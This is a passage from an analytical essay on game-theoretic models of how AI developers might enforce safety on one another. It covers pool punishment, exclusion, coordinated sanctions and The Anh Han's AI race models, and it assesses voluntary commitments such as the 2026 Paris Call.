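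Competition between groups could do this. In models of group selection, groups that punish free riders cooperate more and so outdo other groups. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, explain that even a modest advantage may be enough because few people break the rules where punishers are common, so punishers rarely have to act and are barely worse off than second-order free riders. In the example above, an enforcer is only 0.1 points behind when violators make up 2% of the population. The three had developed this idea with Richerson in a 2003 model.

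*Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* lists migration into successful groups and imitation of prestigious ones as ways group selection can work without groups destroying each other. An alliance of developers might grow this way if customers preferred its products and engineers preferred to work there. But the alliance has to keep a good part of the benefit of its enforcement. If an accident at any developer damages trust in all of them, outsiders share that benefit while only members do the enforcing. Group selection thus helps keep punishment stable and can spread it from a group where it is already common, but it does little for isolated enforcers among violators.

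### Paying for enforcement in advance

Developers could also pay into a joint body that tests models and penalizes violators, an arrangement called pool punishment. This makes second-order free-riding easier to detect but also more tempting, since a developer that doesn't join saves the fee every year. Sigmund and colleagues showed in 2010 that pool punishment is more stable than peer punishment only if the pool also punishes those who don't pay into it, according to *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* (Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu, 2017).

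In a small case from Ozono and colleagues, four people each have one token, which they can keep or pay into a fund. The fund spends everything it receives on fining those who didn't pay, and each token it spends takes one token from them. If three people pay, the fourth keeps one token and loses three. If two pay, the other two each lose the token they kept. If only one pays, the other three each lose a third of a token and keep the rest. Paying is therefore stable when it is common, but a lone payer gains nothing from it. A more effective fund, which takes three tokens for every one it spends, lowers the number of payers needed but doesn't remove the problem.

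Ozono and colleagues then tested which offenders a fund should punish first. Groups of four played 15 rounds of a public goods game with a return of 0.4 per token. After each round, players received nine more tokens and decided how many to give to the fund. The fund fined the worst offender first and continued down the list until it ran out of tokens. In the first experiment, each token in the fund took one token from an offender.

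| Whom the fund punished | Support for the fund | Contributions to the common project |
|---|---|---|
| Only those who gave little to the project | Low | Low |
| Only those who gave little to the fund | High | Low |
| Low givers to the project, then low givers to the fund | Low | Low |
| Low givers to the fund, then low givers to the project | High | High |

When the fund punished non-cooperators first, it often had no money left to punish non-payers, so players stopped paying. When it punished non-payers first, it collected enough to punish non-cooperators as well. In a second experiment, each token in the fund took three from an offender, so the fund had enough for both kinds of punishment and the order made no difference. But a fund that never punished non-payers still did badly.

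An industry body with a tight budget might therefore do better to collect its members' fees before it investigates their models. But a body that only enforces its own funding can have plenty of money and still achieve nothing, as the second row of the table shows. In the first experiment, even groups with the successful arrangement did not end up with more money than the other groups, because players kept paying for the fund after everyone had started to cooperate.

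Given a choice, people seem willing to bear this cost. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012) let participants choose between a paid enforcer and punishing others themselves. Most chose the paid enforcer when it also punished second-order free-riders, although they had to pay it even when nobody misbehaved. Ozono and colleagues point out that punishment was unusually cheap in this experiment. In groups of five, half a token from one player was enough to fine the other four one token each.

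It is harder to explain how such a body would begin. In *Sanctions as honest signals*, Schoenmakers, Hilbe and colleagues (2014) find that pool punishment can evolve on its own only if people are free not to take part in the common project. It is more likely to evolve when payments into the pool are visible in advance and so act as a signal. If developers had to deposit money with a testing body before they started training their models, a would-be violator could see that the body had the means to act. An announcement without money behind it would be much weaker evidence of this.

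### Clubs that members can leave, and clubs that throw them out

The freedom to stay out helps because it limits how much free riders can take. In an example of Sigmund's, an experimenter triples whatever players put into a common project and divides the result equally. A player in a group of six gets back only 50 cents of each dollar they contribute, so free riding pays, but in a group of two they get back $1.50, so contributing pays whatever the other player does. When free riders are common, the project yields little and people leave for something safer. The remaining groups are small, so contributors do well in them, and enforcers can return because there are few violators to punish.

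Sigmund traces this solution to the political scientist James Fowler. It allows punishers to invade if two or more cooperators together earn more than people who stay out. Second-order free riders can still weaken enforcement and let free riders back in, but free riders then make the project unattractive, people leave, and the cycle begins again. In the models, these breakdowns are rare and short, and cooperation backed by punishment prevails most of the time.

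A voluntary safety consortium would only partly resemble this arrangement. A developer that declines to join still sells AI in the same market, where it can take customers from the members and its accidents can hurt them. To stay out in the model's sense, it would have to stop building competitive AI systems. The mechanism is more plausible for narrow projects, such as a shared test facility that benefits only its users.

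Sasaki and Uchida examine the opposite case, in which members expel free riders. In their example, each member of a group of five can contribute 1 unit, and the total is tripled and shared equally. If four contribute and one doesn't, each contributor earns a net 1.4. If one of them expels the free rider, the same total is divided among four people and each contributor earns 2. Expulsion costs the member who carries it out 0.1, leaving 1.9, so this kind of punishment can leave the punisher better off than tolerating the free rider.

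Exclusion can spread even from a single excluder. An excluder in a group with four free riders expels them all and keeps the whole return on its own contribution. It earns 2 minus the cost of four expulsions, while the free riders earn nothing, so the strategy works as long as each expulsion costs less than 0.5. Second-order free riders, who contribute but leave the expelling to others, don't eliminate the excluders either. They do better than excluders when someone else in the group expels the free riders, but they suffer when nobody does. Excluders face that situation less often because every group they are in has at least one excluder. The population settles on a mixture of excluders and other contributors, and the occasional arrival of free riders helps the excluders persist.

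Exclusion is thus a rare solution that can both spread when few use it and remain stable when most do, but only under demanding conditions. It must work reliably and barely reduce the excluder's payoff, and one excluder must be able to remove several free riders. If each excluder can remove only one, exclusion no longer spreads among free riders. Sasaki and Uchida also assume that members can notice free riding with little or no loss to their payoffs. If monitoring lowers excluders' payoffs, contributors who don't monitor outcompete them and full cooperation is no longer stable. A lone excluder also succeeds only if the project is worth carrying out alone.

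AI developers could form a club around things they already have reason to share, such as information about cyberattacks, libraries of dangerous test questions or joint insurance, and deny access to any developer that skipped agreed tests. In the example where safety costs 10, a developer will skip the tests and accept expulsion unless access is worth more than 10 to it. A joint refusal to supply chips or computing power would hurt a violator far more, but a cloud company that took part would lose a paying customer, whereas expelling a club member leaves more for the others.

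### Punishing only with enough allies

In most of these models, enforcers act alone and punish every violation they see. People outside the laboratory seem to be more careful. Ozono and colleagues cite an anthropological survey in which individuals in small-scale societies very rarely punished free riders. Boyd and colleagues draw on ethnographic work to argue that punishment in such societies is usually collective. People first gossip about the offender, find out whether others agree, and act when they expect to succeed. Their 2010 model, published in *Science*, includes these habits and is the most complete answer to both of Sigmund's riddles.

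In the model, people from a large population form random groups of n = 18. Each group stays together for T = 25 rounds on average. A member who cooperates gives up c to produce a benefit b, which all 18 share equally. The population contains punishers and nonpunishers. A group's first round has three stages.

1. Punishers signal that they are willing to punish, which is costly. Nonpunishers don't signal.
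2. Members decide whether to cooperate. Punishers do so only if at least t others have signalled. Nonpunishers defect.
3. If there are enough signallers, they jointly punish everyone who defected. Otherwise they do nothing.

Members do not signal in later rounds. If the group punished the last defection, everybody cooperates, except that each member fails to do so 10% of the time. Nonpunishers thus respond to actual punishment but not to threats.

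Boyd and colleagues also assume that punishing becomes cheaper with company. If there are m punishers, each pays

k / m^a

to punish one defector, where k is the cost of doing it alone. With a = 1, the punishers would simply divide a fixed bill. Boyd and colleagues set a = 2, so that the bill itself shrinks, on the grounds that a heavily outnumbered target can't do much harm in return. They set k, the signalling cost and the loss to a punished defector all at 1.5 times the cost of cooperating. If cooperating costs 10, as safety does in the earlier examples, k is 15.

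| Punishers in the group | Cost to each of punishing one defector | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 0.19 | 1.67 |

The difference between punishing alone and punishing together is largest in the first round, when all nonpunishers defect. A lone punisher facing 17 defectors would lose 255. Four punishers facing 14 defectors lose about 13 each, plus 15 for the signal. After that, nearly everybody cooperates. If b is twice c, this cooperation is worth roughly 9 per round to each member, but a punisher loses about 3 of that by punishing the remaining lapses and being punished for its own. Over another 24 rounds, each of the four gains several times what it lost in the first.

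Second-order free-riders can't easily exploit this arrangement, because the threshold makes some punishers indispensable. Suppose each punisher acts only if there are at least three others (t = 3). In a group with exactly four punishers, if one stopped, the other three would not punish and nobody would cooperate. If there were five, one could stop and the rest would still punish. Three punishers would spend resources on signals that achieve nothing. Punishers therefore gain only in groups that just reach the threshold, and whether they spread depends on how common such groups are.

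This produces two stable outcomes. In one, there are no punishers, and a new punisher almost never finds enough allies, so it loses by signalling. In the other, punishers and nonpunishers coexist, and many groups cooperate. A critical share of punishers separates the two. A higher threshold leads to more punishers in the stable mixture but also raises the critical share. If b is only twice c, thresholds of one or two allies can't sustain punishment, because such small groups of punishers lose more than they gain.

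Boyd and colleagues introduce two more types to see whether they would undermine the mixture. The first never punishes but cooperates once enough others signal. It replaces the ordinary nonpunishers and then coexists with the punishers, whose share hardly changes. The second sends the signal but leaves the punishing to others. To keep such liars from invading, signalling must reduce the sender's payoff by enough.

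Punishers need a critical share of the population to get started, unless they meet each other more often than they would by chance. Boyd and colleagues set the relatedness within groups at r = 0.07, a rough estimate for human foraging groups. As a simplified illustration, suppose that each of the 17 other members of a rare punisher's group has an independent 7% chance of also being a punisher. The rare punisher then has at least three allies in about 11% of groups. If punishers were one in a thousand and groups formed at random, this would happen in fewer than one in a million groups.

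With this much assortment, punishers can spread when rare if b is four times c and the threshold is between one and three allies, so a population without punishers is no longer stable. If b is only twice c, or the threshold is higher, punishers still need a critical share. At a threshold of three allies, groups obtain about two thirds of the gains from cooperation that higher thresholds would bring, with as few as four of 18 members punishing. But nothing in the model then raises the threshold, so groups don't obtain the remaining third.

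For AI developers, the closest counterpart would be a conditional pledge. A developer would promise that, once a stated number of others had made the same pledge, it would run agreed tests and stop doing business with anyone who didn't. To make the promise credible, it could deposit money or open its records to an auditor. If too few others signed, it would lose only what it had spent on the pledge, rather than paying for safety and enforcement while its rivals paid for neither. But developers would remain unconstrained until enough of them had signed.

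Developers, too, could plausibly lose less by imposing sanctions jointly. A company that stops supplying a violator by itself may lose the contract to a competitor and face a lawsuit alone. If every major supplier refuses, none loses the contract to another, and the violator has less power to retaliate. Developers that choose research partners and suppliers by their safety record could also create assortment, in which safe developers deal mostly with one another. But the pledge would spread from a small start only if the industry gained several times what it gave up for safety, and nobody has measured that ratio for AI. García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, add that those who punish cooperators can also coordinate, which limits the stability of such arrangements.

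Group members can also coordinate by leaving punishment to one member. *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2015) describes an experiment in which punishing cost some group members less than others. Without discussing it, they tended to leave punishment to the member with the lowest cost, who often punished even at a net loss. An AI industry might similarly rely on its largest cloud company or chip supplier. Henrich and Boyd (2001) cite a consistent result from Boyd and Richerson's 1992 work, that punishment can increase at first if punishers privately gain more than they lose by it, but only to a modest frequency. An industry may therefore get only a few self-interested enforcers, and whether they are enough depends on how much each can do.

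### Outside help for private enforcers

Governments could support private enforcement without taking it over. In the example with a punishing cost of 5, a subsidy of 1 to each enforcer would cancel its disadvantage against second-order free-riders when violators make up 20% of the population, and would put enforcers ahead when violators are rarer. It would not be enough for the first enforcer among violators, who is 15 points behind. In the equations of *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, a small reward for punishers likewise makes a population of punishers stable, but a population of defectors is also stable.

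The same work also simulates 10,000 players on a grid, where each plays a prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours. Some cooperators punish defectors, some reward other cooperators, and some do neither. An institution can pay a bonus of 1 to any of these types. Paying ordinary cooperators had almost no effect on cooperation compared with having no institution. Paying the punishers, alone or together with the rewarders, raised it most. The bonus worked only when the punishment was severe enough. With a punishing cost of 0.6, cooperation disappeared under every policy when a punisher took 0.4 or 1 from a defector, and improved markedly when it took 3. Defecting against a cooperator brought a payoff of 2, so only the penalty of 3 outweighed it.

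For AI, this suggests that a government might achieve more by paying the investigation costs of developers that report violations than by subsidizing every developer that complies. Rewards may also help to create an enforcement body. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, 2015) shows that in very large populations, where pool punishment otherwise rarely emerges, a matching fund for cooperators can lead from general free riding to pool punishment. It matters that the fund also rewards those who pay for punishment. Once the punishment pool is established, the reward fund disappears.

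A government can also do damage by penalizing those who enforce cooperation. In the *Co-evolution* simulations, cooperation increased when the institution penalized defectors, but when it penalized players who punished or rewarded their neighbours, it broke up their enforcement and left the population worse off. Competition law could have this effect on AI developers, since a joint refusal to deal with an unsafe rival can closely resemble a cartel driving out a competitor. The authorities would have good reason to be suspicious, because the same punishment can enforce a harmful agreement just as well. Developers that want to police each other may therefore need a government to approve their rules and a way for accused developers to appeal to someone other than their competitors.

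## The view that penalties should fall only on broken commitments

A third view is that developers should be free to choose whether to promise safety, and that penalties should fall only on those who make that promise and break it. Fines and boycotts treat every unconstrained developer as a wrongdoer, but some risks are worth taking, and a regulator that punishes every shortcut will stop those too. The main support for this view is a series of mathematical models of an AI race by The Anh Han of Teesside University and several co-authors. In these models, punishing all unsafe development can leave the competing teams worse off than punishing none of it.

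### A race that speed decides

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) introduced the race between SAFE and UNSAFE teams mentioned earlier. In its basic form, two teams must each complete W steps. A safe team completes one step per round at a cost of c, and an unsafe team completes s steps (more than one) at no cost. The teams split a market income of b per round in proportion to their speeds. The first team to finish wins a prize B, and teams that tie share it. A team that ignores safety throughout has a probability p_r of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned, and one that ignores safety half the time runs half that risk.

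The payoffs are averages per round:

| | Against a safe team | Against an unsafe team |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | B/(2W) − c + b/2 | −c + b/(s + 1) |
| Always unsafe | (1 − p_r)(sB/W + sb/(s + 1)) | (1 − p_r)(sB/(2W) + b/2) |

An unsafe team needs only W/s rounds, so if it wins alone, it earns sB/W per round from the prize. In the main example, s = 1.5, W = 100, B = 10,000, b = 4 and c = 1. A team that wins alone at normal speed earns 100 per round from the prize, so b and c hardly matter and the figures below omit them. Two safe teams then earn 50 each per round, and a safe team that races an unsafe one earns nothing.

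| Disaster probability p_r | Unsafe team against a safe one | Each of two unsafe teams | Each of two safe teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 120 | 60 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 30 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 45 | 22.5 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 15 | 7.5 | 50 |

Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones when B/(2W) > (1 − p_r)sB/(2W), which simplifies to

p_r > 1 − 1/s

To find out which behaviour spreads, Han and colleagues ask which is risk-dominant, meaning which earns more when both are equally common. A safe team earns B/(2W) from one kind of opponent and nothing from the other. An unsafe team earns (1 − p_r)sB/W from one and half as much from the other. Safety is therefore risk-dominant when

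p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

For s = 1.5, the two boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range above 0.78 the compliance zone, where safety is better for the teams collectively and selection favors it. The dilemma zone lies between 0.33 and 0.78, where the teams would be better off if all were safe but selection makes them unsafe. The innovation zone lies below 0.33, where two reckless teams earn more on average than two careful ones because finishing sooner more than makes up for the occasional disaster. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should intervene only in the dilemma zone.

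Risk dominance doesn't guarantee that safety can spread from a small minority. In a very large population with the same payoffs, safety is stable when common if the disaster probability p_r exceeds 1 − 1/(2s), or about 0.67. But for safety to spread, safe teams must already make up more than about 82% of the population when p_r is 0.7, and about 18% when it is 0.9. Safe teams can't spread when rare at any risk short of certain disaster, because they win nothing against unsafe rivals. Even in the compliance zone, then, an industry that starts out reckless needs luck or outside help to become safe. Safety is even harder to achieve in larger races. With five teams instead of two, the upper boundary rises from 0.78 to 0.94, because there is a greater chance that at least one team is unsafe and wins.

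### Why ordinary fines are too small for this race

Neither boundary contains b, c or B. As long as the prize is far larger than everything else, the alignment tax that matters is lost speed. The money a team spends on safety makes almost no difference, and neither do sanctions that reach only ordinary income. Han and colleagues tested two penalties for unsafe teams caught by inspectors. The first took away a team's market income for that round, and the second took it away for all later rounds as well. In a short race, neither penalty moved the boundaries.

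In the table, at a disaster probability of 0.6, an unsafe team earns 60 against a safe rival, 10 more than a second safe team would, so an expected sanction above 10 per round would keep a safe population safe. For safe teams to start replacing unsafe ones, the sanction would have to exceed 30, because a lone safe team earns nothing while the unsafe teams earn 30. Deterrence can still work in this model, but the penalty has to reduce either the prize or the speed that wins it, because the two teams' combined market income is only 4 per round.

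Retaliation in kind doesn't help either. A conditional team that starts safe and then copies its rival's last move falls behind in the first round and never catches up, although this strategy protects cooperation in many other repeated games.

The results change when the prize is very distant, say a million steps away, because everyday income then matters more. With no monitoring and the same b and c, two unsafe teams earn more than two safe ones only if p_r is below 0.5. But the conditional strategy is risk-dominant against the unsafe one once p_r exceeds 0.25. Between those values, teams in the model are more cautious than is good for them, and Han and colleagues suggest less monitoring. So a regulator would need to know both how close the prize is and how dangerous the race is.

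### When punishment works too well

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds a peer punisher to the short race. The punisher always plays safe, and if its rival was unsafe in the previous round, it slows that rival by s_β but also slows itself by s_α. In practice, a developer might do this by reporting misconduct to the authorities or refusing to share research.

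Suppose first that both teams slow down equally. Let r be the number of rounds that the unsafe team now needs to finish:

r = (W − s_α)/(s − s_α)

The unsafe team still wins, but its prize is now worth only B/r per round. The punisher is risk-dominant when (1 − p_r)(sB/(2W) + B/r) < B/(2W), or

p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r)

With no slowing, r is W/s and the boundary stays at 0.78. If both teams slow by 1, the punisher stops completely and the unsafe team slows to a speed of 0.5, so the unsafe team needs 198 rounds instead of 67 and the boundary falls to about 0.60. If both stop completely, the boundary falls to 0.33 and the dilemma zone disappears. Even very wasteful punishment can therefore promote safety here, whereas in ordinary cooperation games punishment has to hurt its target much more than the punisher. The improvement isn't permanent, because safe teams that never punish do just as well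 as punishers when everyone is safe, and once these non-punishers have drifted in, unsafe teams can return.

When punishment is efficient, with s_β = 1 and s_α = 0.3, the punisher moves at 0.7 and its target at 0.5, so the punisher wins after about 142 rounds. It earns about 70 per round, more than the 50 it would have earned against another safe team. A safe team that didn't punish would have earned nothing against the same opponent. Punishing is therefore profitable in itself, which removes the disadvantage that enforcers had against second-order free-riders in the earlier models. A lone punisher can even invade a population of unsafe teams if 70 is more than the 75(1 − p_r) they earn against each other, which is true when the disaster probability p_r is above roughly 6%.

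However, 6% is far below the 33% at which safety becomes better for the teams. At a disaster probability of 20%, each team in an unsafe population earns 60 per round. If punishers take over, each team earns 50. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. It occurs without any regulator because slowing a rival is a good way to win.

How seriously to take this depends on whether real sanctions can work like the one in the example, which cuts a rival's speed by two thirds and the punisher's by less than a third. Refusing to share research probably wouldn't have that effect on a leading developer, but cutting off its chip supply might. Han and colleagues acknowledge that developers could sabotage competitors for selfish reasons, but they model only safe teams punishing unsafe ones.

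### Rewards do less harm, partly because they do not last

The same model contains a rewarding strategy. A rewarder is always safe, and when its rival is safe too, it speeds that rival up by s_β and slows itself by s_α, for instance by lending staff or sharing knowledge. Two rewarders help each other and both advance at 1 + s_β − s_α. They are risk-dominant against unsafe teams when

p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s)

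This improves on ordinary safe teams only if the receiver gains more from the help than the giver loses by providing it. With s_β = 1 and s_α = 0.3, the boundary falls from 0.78 to about 0.62.

Ordinary safe teams, however, exploit rewarders by accepting their help without giving any, and win the whole prize. Rewarders can replace unsafe teams, but ordinary safe teams then replace the rewarders, and unsafe teams can replace the ordinary safe teams. Rewarders stay rare and mainly serve as an intermediate step from unsafe to safe behaviour.

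This weakness also makes rewards harmless in the innovation zone. They don't slow unsafe teams down, and the safe teams that exploit the rewarders soon lose to unsafe ones. The population then goes back to taking risks, which is the best outcome there under the model's assumptions. No similar group exploits punishers and drives them out.

In the dilemma zone, punishment is usually at least as effective as rewards. Rewards do better only when they set the giver back a lot and help the receiver much more, as when s_α = 1.5 and s_β = 3. If developers can use both, punishers, who accept rewards without giving any, outcompete rewarders, and the results look the same as with punishment alone. A government that wanted the gentler outcome would have to restrain private punishment as well as pay for rewards. Han and colleagues recommend rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and strong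 sanctions when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products.

### Letting developers choose whether to be bound

Regulators rarely know which zone they are in. To find out, they must estimate the chance of disaster and the speed gained by cutting corners, and for a new technology they may learn both only after it has spread too widely to control. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, propose voluntary commitments as a way around this problem. Before the race, each team may offer to commit itself to safety. The agreement takes effect only if both teams accept it, and only a team that then breaks it can be punished. A team that openly declines is free to take risks.

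The model has five strategies:

| Strategy | Offers to commit? | If both have committed | If there is no agreement | Punishes cheats? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing signatory | Yes | Safe | Unsafe | Yes |
| Non-punishing signatory | Yes | Safe | Unsafe | No |
| Cheat | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe | No |
| Open risk-taker | No | – | Unsafe | No |
| Independent safe team | No | – | Safe | No |

Honest signatories play safe only with a partner who has also signed. When one meets an open risk-taker, both race unsafely and each earns 75(1 − p_r), so the signatory isn't exploited. When two honest signatories meet, each earns 50. Signing is therefore better for a developer when 50 is more than 75(1 − p_r), that is, when p_r is above one third. Safety is better for the teams collectively above the same threshold, so developers deciding for themselves whether an agreement is worth having will sign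 when safety is also better for the group.

Honest signatories can also spread from very small numbers. A lone signatory does as well as the open risk-takers around it, and does better than them once it meets another. In a large population, signatories need no minimum share to spread, except to offset any payoff lost in offering the commitment. The conditional punishers of Boyd and colleagues were similarly protected when rare, but they needed several allies in one group rather than just one partner, and they gave up some payoff to signal before they knew whether they had those allies.

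Punishment is still necessary because some teams cheat by signing the commitment and then breaking it. If the other signatory doesn't punish, the cheat wins the whole prize unless there is a disaster. If the other signatory does punish, and the punishment is efficient, the cheat loses the race. If punishment slows both teams by 1, the cheat still wins the race, but much later, and some cheats persist in the simulations. Han and colleagues suggest that damaging a violator's public reputation might be an effective alternative.

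The next table compares the results with those of a punisher who sanctions all unsafe behaviour.

| Zone | Punishing all unsafe teams | Punishing only broken commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation (p_r below 0.33) | Cheap, strong punishment suppresses risks worth taking | Open risk-takers dominate |
| Lower part of the dilemma zone | Much unsafe behaviour if punishment is inefficient | Punishing signatories dominate, with less unsafe behaviour overall |
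| Upper part of the dilemma zone, and compliance | Mostly safe | Independent safe teams dominate |

An outside institution can punish instead of the signatories, and Han and colleagues mention the European Union and the United Nations as examples. Enforcement then slows only the offender, but the results are similar. If the institution slows every unsafe team by 1, an unsafe team's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5, and it loses to a safe team even when its risk was worth taking. A milder sanction of 0.5 only removes the speed advantage, so it suppresses fewer worthwhile risks but is also less effective in the dilemma zone. Limiting sanctions to signatories mostly avoids this trade-off.

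Han and colleagues argue that ordinary legal contracts could provide such commitments. They contrast this with the Windfall Clause, an earlier proposal for developers to promise in advance to share a large part of any enormous profit with society. The clause would need much new legal machinery. It would also do little to slow this race unless developers gave up nearly all of the prize, since halving it barely moves either boundary.

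### Harm to people outside the race

In these models, "collectively better" means only that the competing teams' average payoff is higher. The models include no harm to anyone outside the race. If a disaster occurs, an unsafe team loses its own earnings. In an extension of the 2019 model, a safe rival also loses some or all of its earnings, but this changes nothing in a short race, because a safe team that has lost to an unsafe one has very little to lose.

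It isn't hard to add outsiders. Suppose that a disaster in a race between two unsafe teams costs the rest of society k times the value of the prize. Two safe teams produce one prize in W rounds. Two unsafe teams work s times as fast, and each of their races produces a prize with probability 1 − p_r and a loss of k prizes with probability p_r. Safety is better for everyone together when 1 > s[(1 − p_r) − k·p_r], or

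p_r > (1 − 1/s)/(1 + k)

| Harm to outsiders, as a multiple of the prize | Disaster probability above which safety is better (s = 1.5) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 10 | 3% |
| 100 | 0.3% |

The upper boundary stays at 0.78, because teams that don't bear the harm have no reason to respond to it. The dilemma zone therefore expands downwards to cover most of the innovation zone. If the harm to outsiders from a disaster would be ten times the value of the prize, the case for regulation begins at 3% instead of 33%.

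Voluntary commitments don't help in the added range. Whether a team signs still depends on its own earnings, so below a disaster probability of one third, open risk-takers outcompete signatories however much damage they do to others. The freedom to decline, which protected worthwhile innovation in the original model, now protects developers whose gains come at other people's expense. Penalties that the model counted as over-regulation are no longer excessive in this range. Most of the possible harm from misuse of AI in biology or a loss of control over AI systems would fall on outsiders, which is a strong reason not to leave such risks to pledges.

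The calculation can also favour speed if success benefits outsiders, for example through new medicines, because they lose something when it is delayed. If outsiders would gain the equivalent of ten prizes from success and lose the equivalent of ten from disaster, safety becomes better above about 17%. That is still well below 33%, but someone who expects the benefits to be much larger than the harms would put the boundary higher.

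A second assumption favours risk-taking even before effects on outsiders are considered. Because the model averages payoffs per round, a prize that arrives after 67 rounds is worth 50% more than the same prize after 100. This makes more sense for a company that can go straight on to the next race than for a one-time transition to very powerful AI, where it may matter much more whether things go well than whether they happen a few years sooner. If only the total prize counts, two unsafe teams earn (1 − p_r)B/2 each and two safe teams earn B/2 each, so the innovation zone almost disappears. Voluntary commitments would then do better than in the published model, since two honest signatories would earn more than two open risk-takers at practically any level of risk. The omission of outsiders is therefore a real problem for the view, while the emphasis on speed mostly exaggerates the danger of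 over-regulation.

### Why a developer would sign

In the race model, a developer signs because its signature makes its only rival act safely too. A signature achieves less in a market with many developers. If an agreement needed all of five teams to sign, and each had an independent 90% chance of being willing, it would come into force only 59% of the time. Han and colleagues expect similar results with more teams but leave commitments among more than two teams to future work.

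If one developer's signature doesn't affect the others, developers will sign only if signing brings some other benefit. In the earlier example, safety costs 10 and violators face an expected sanction of 12. If the sanction applies only to signatories, a developer that declines to sign saves 10 and risks nothing, so nobody signs. A government could change this by reserving something for signatories, such as public contracts or subsidized computing power. Suppose this benefit is worth 11.

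| | No penalty for cheating | Expected penalty of 12 for cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Sign and comply | 1 | 1 |
| Sign and cheat | 11 | −1 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |

Signing a commitment and keeping it is a developer's best choice only when signatories receive a benefit and those who break the commitment are penalized. A benefit alone attracts developers that want contracts without doing the safety work. Wrongful penalties would also do more damage than under a general law, because they would fall only on developers that volunteered, and careful developers might be the first to decline to sign.

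Another possibility is to make the prize itself conditional on safety. Han and colleagues point out that a company that wins a vaccine race can't sell its product until it has shown regulators that the product is safe, whereas the winner of an AI race can usually deploy at once. Requiring approval before release would affect the largest payoff in the model, which ordinary fines leave unchanged. But the requirement would be compulsory, and regulators would again have to decide which risks are acceptable.

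### The Paris Call

A recent agreement includes the voluntary part of the proposal but not the sanctions. On 9 November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and several other companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by French president Emmanuel Macron. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts ten companies and six countries. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine of each, including Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but not the company Sakana AI.

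The developers promised to disclose what their models can do and which risks they know of, and to build mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The declaration sets no deadline for these promises and no penalty for breaking them, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power.

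F is zero here, so the expected sanction is zero however well anyone monitors the signatories. In the race model, such a pledge changes nothing in the dilemma zone. At a disaster probability of 0.6, a team that signs and cheats earns 60 against an honest partner that doesn't punish, while an honest team would earn 50. Other developers also learn little from the signature, because cheats can sign as easily as anyone else.

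A vague promise is harder to fix than a missing penalty, because no one can punish a broken commitment without being able to recognize one. A developer that turns away an outside evaluator can argue that an evaluation wasn't appropriate in that case, and the signatories also agreed that outside testing should be consistent with existing practices. In the model, by contrast, a rival can check every round whether a developer has followed the "always safe" rule. An enforceable version of the pledge would need to name the tests, the AI models they apply to and who decides whether a developer has passed.

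The declaration does contain some of what enforcement would need. The signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to improve the sharing of information about serious incidents. The governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. These measures could raise q, the probability that somebody notices a violation. The developers also committed to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, so a signatory government could supply the missing penalty in its own law. The voluntary pledge would then be closer to ordinary regulation for companies under that government's jurisdiction.

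The absence of some competitors may be a bigger obstacle. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, according to Stanciuc, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions. In the model, an honest signatory facing a rival outside the agreement would drop its own precautions, which protects its earnings but not the public. A signatory that stayed safe anyway would be like the independent safe team, which wins nothing against an unsafe rival in a short race. The Paris signatories did not make their commitments conditional on others being safe, so they are formally closer to the second case, though they might not accept falling behind in practice.

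### Pledges that developers can rewrite

A company can also escape punishment by changing its commitment before doing something the original version prohibited. The commitment model doesn't include this strategy, because a team that signs is bound until the race ends. But companies can usually amend safety policies they write for themselves.

The race model illustrates how tempting this would be. If two safe teams have each completed 97 of 100 steps and one withdraws from the agreement, it can cover the last three steps in two unsafe rounds, finish one round before its rival, and win the entire prize instead of half. If a wholly unsafe race has a disaster probability of 0.6, the team's risk is 0.6 × 2/99, or about 1.2%, because only two of its 99 rounds were unsafe. The rival could avoid losing only by withdrawing first, and both teams can work this out in advance.

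The risk of AI development is unlikely to be spread so evenly. The last steps before a very powerful system may be the most dangerous, which would make a late withdrawal less attractive to a cautious company and worse for everyone else. But the calculation explains why the terms for leaving an agreement matter as much as the penalty for breaking it. A developer could agree to give notice and remain bound long enough for its rivals to respond, or to deposit money that it would lose if it left near the end. Han and colleagues observe in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments* that treaties on climate, timber and fisheries have been hard to monitor and enforce because the parties are sovereign. Sovereign parties can also refuse exit terms like these.

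In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han and colleagues still list as an open question which regulations and institutions can steer AI development towards safe outcomes. Whether voluntary commitments can do so depends largely on who would bear the harm. They suit risks that fall mainly on the developers, provided that the promises are specific, breaking them carries a heavy penalty and the main competitors have signed. Where most of the harm would fall on others, developers can benefit by not signing, so a penalty that applies only to signatories misses the firms that most need to be deterred.

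## The view that cheaper safety works better than heavier penalties

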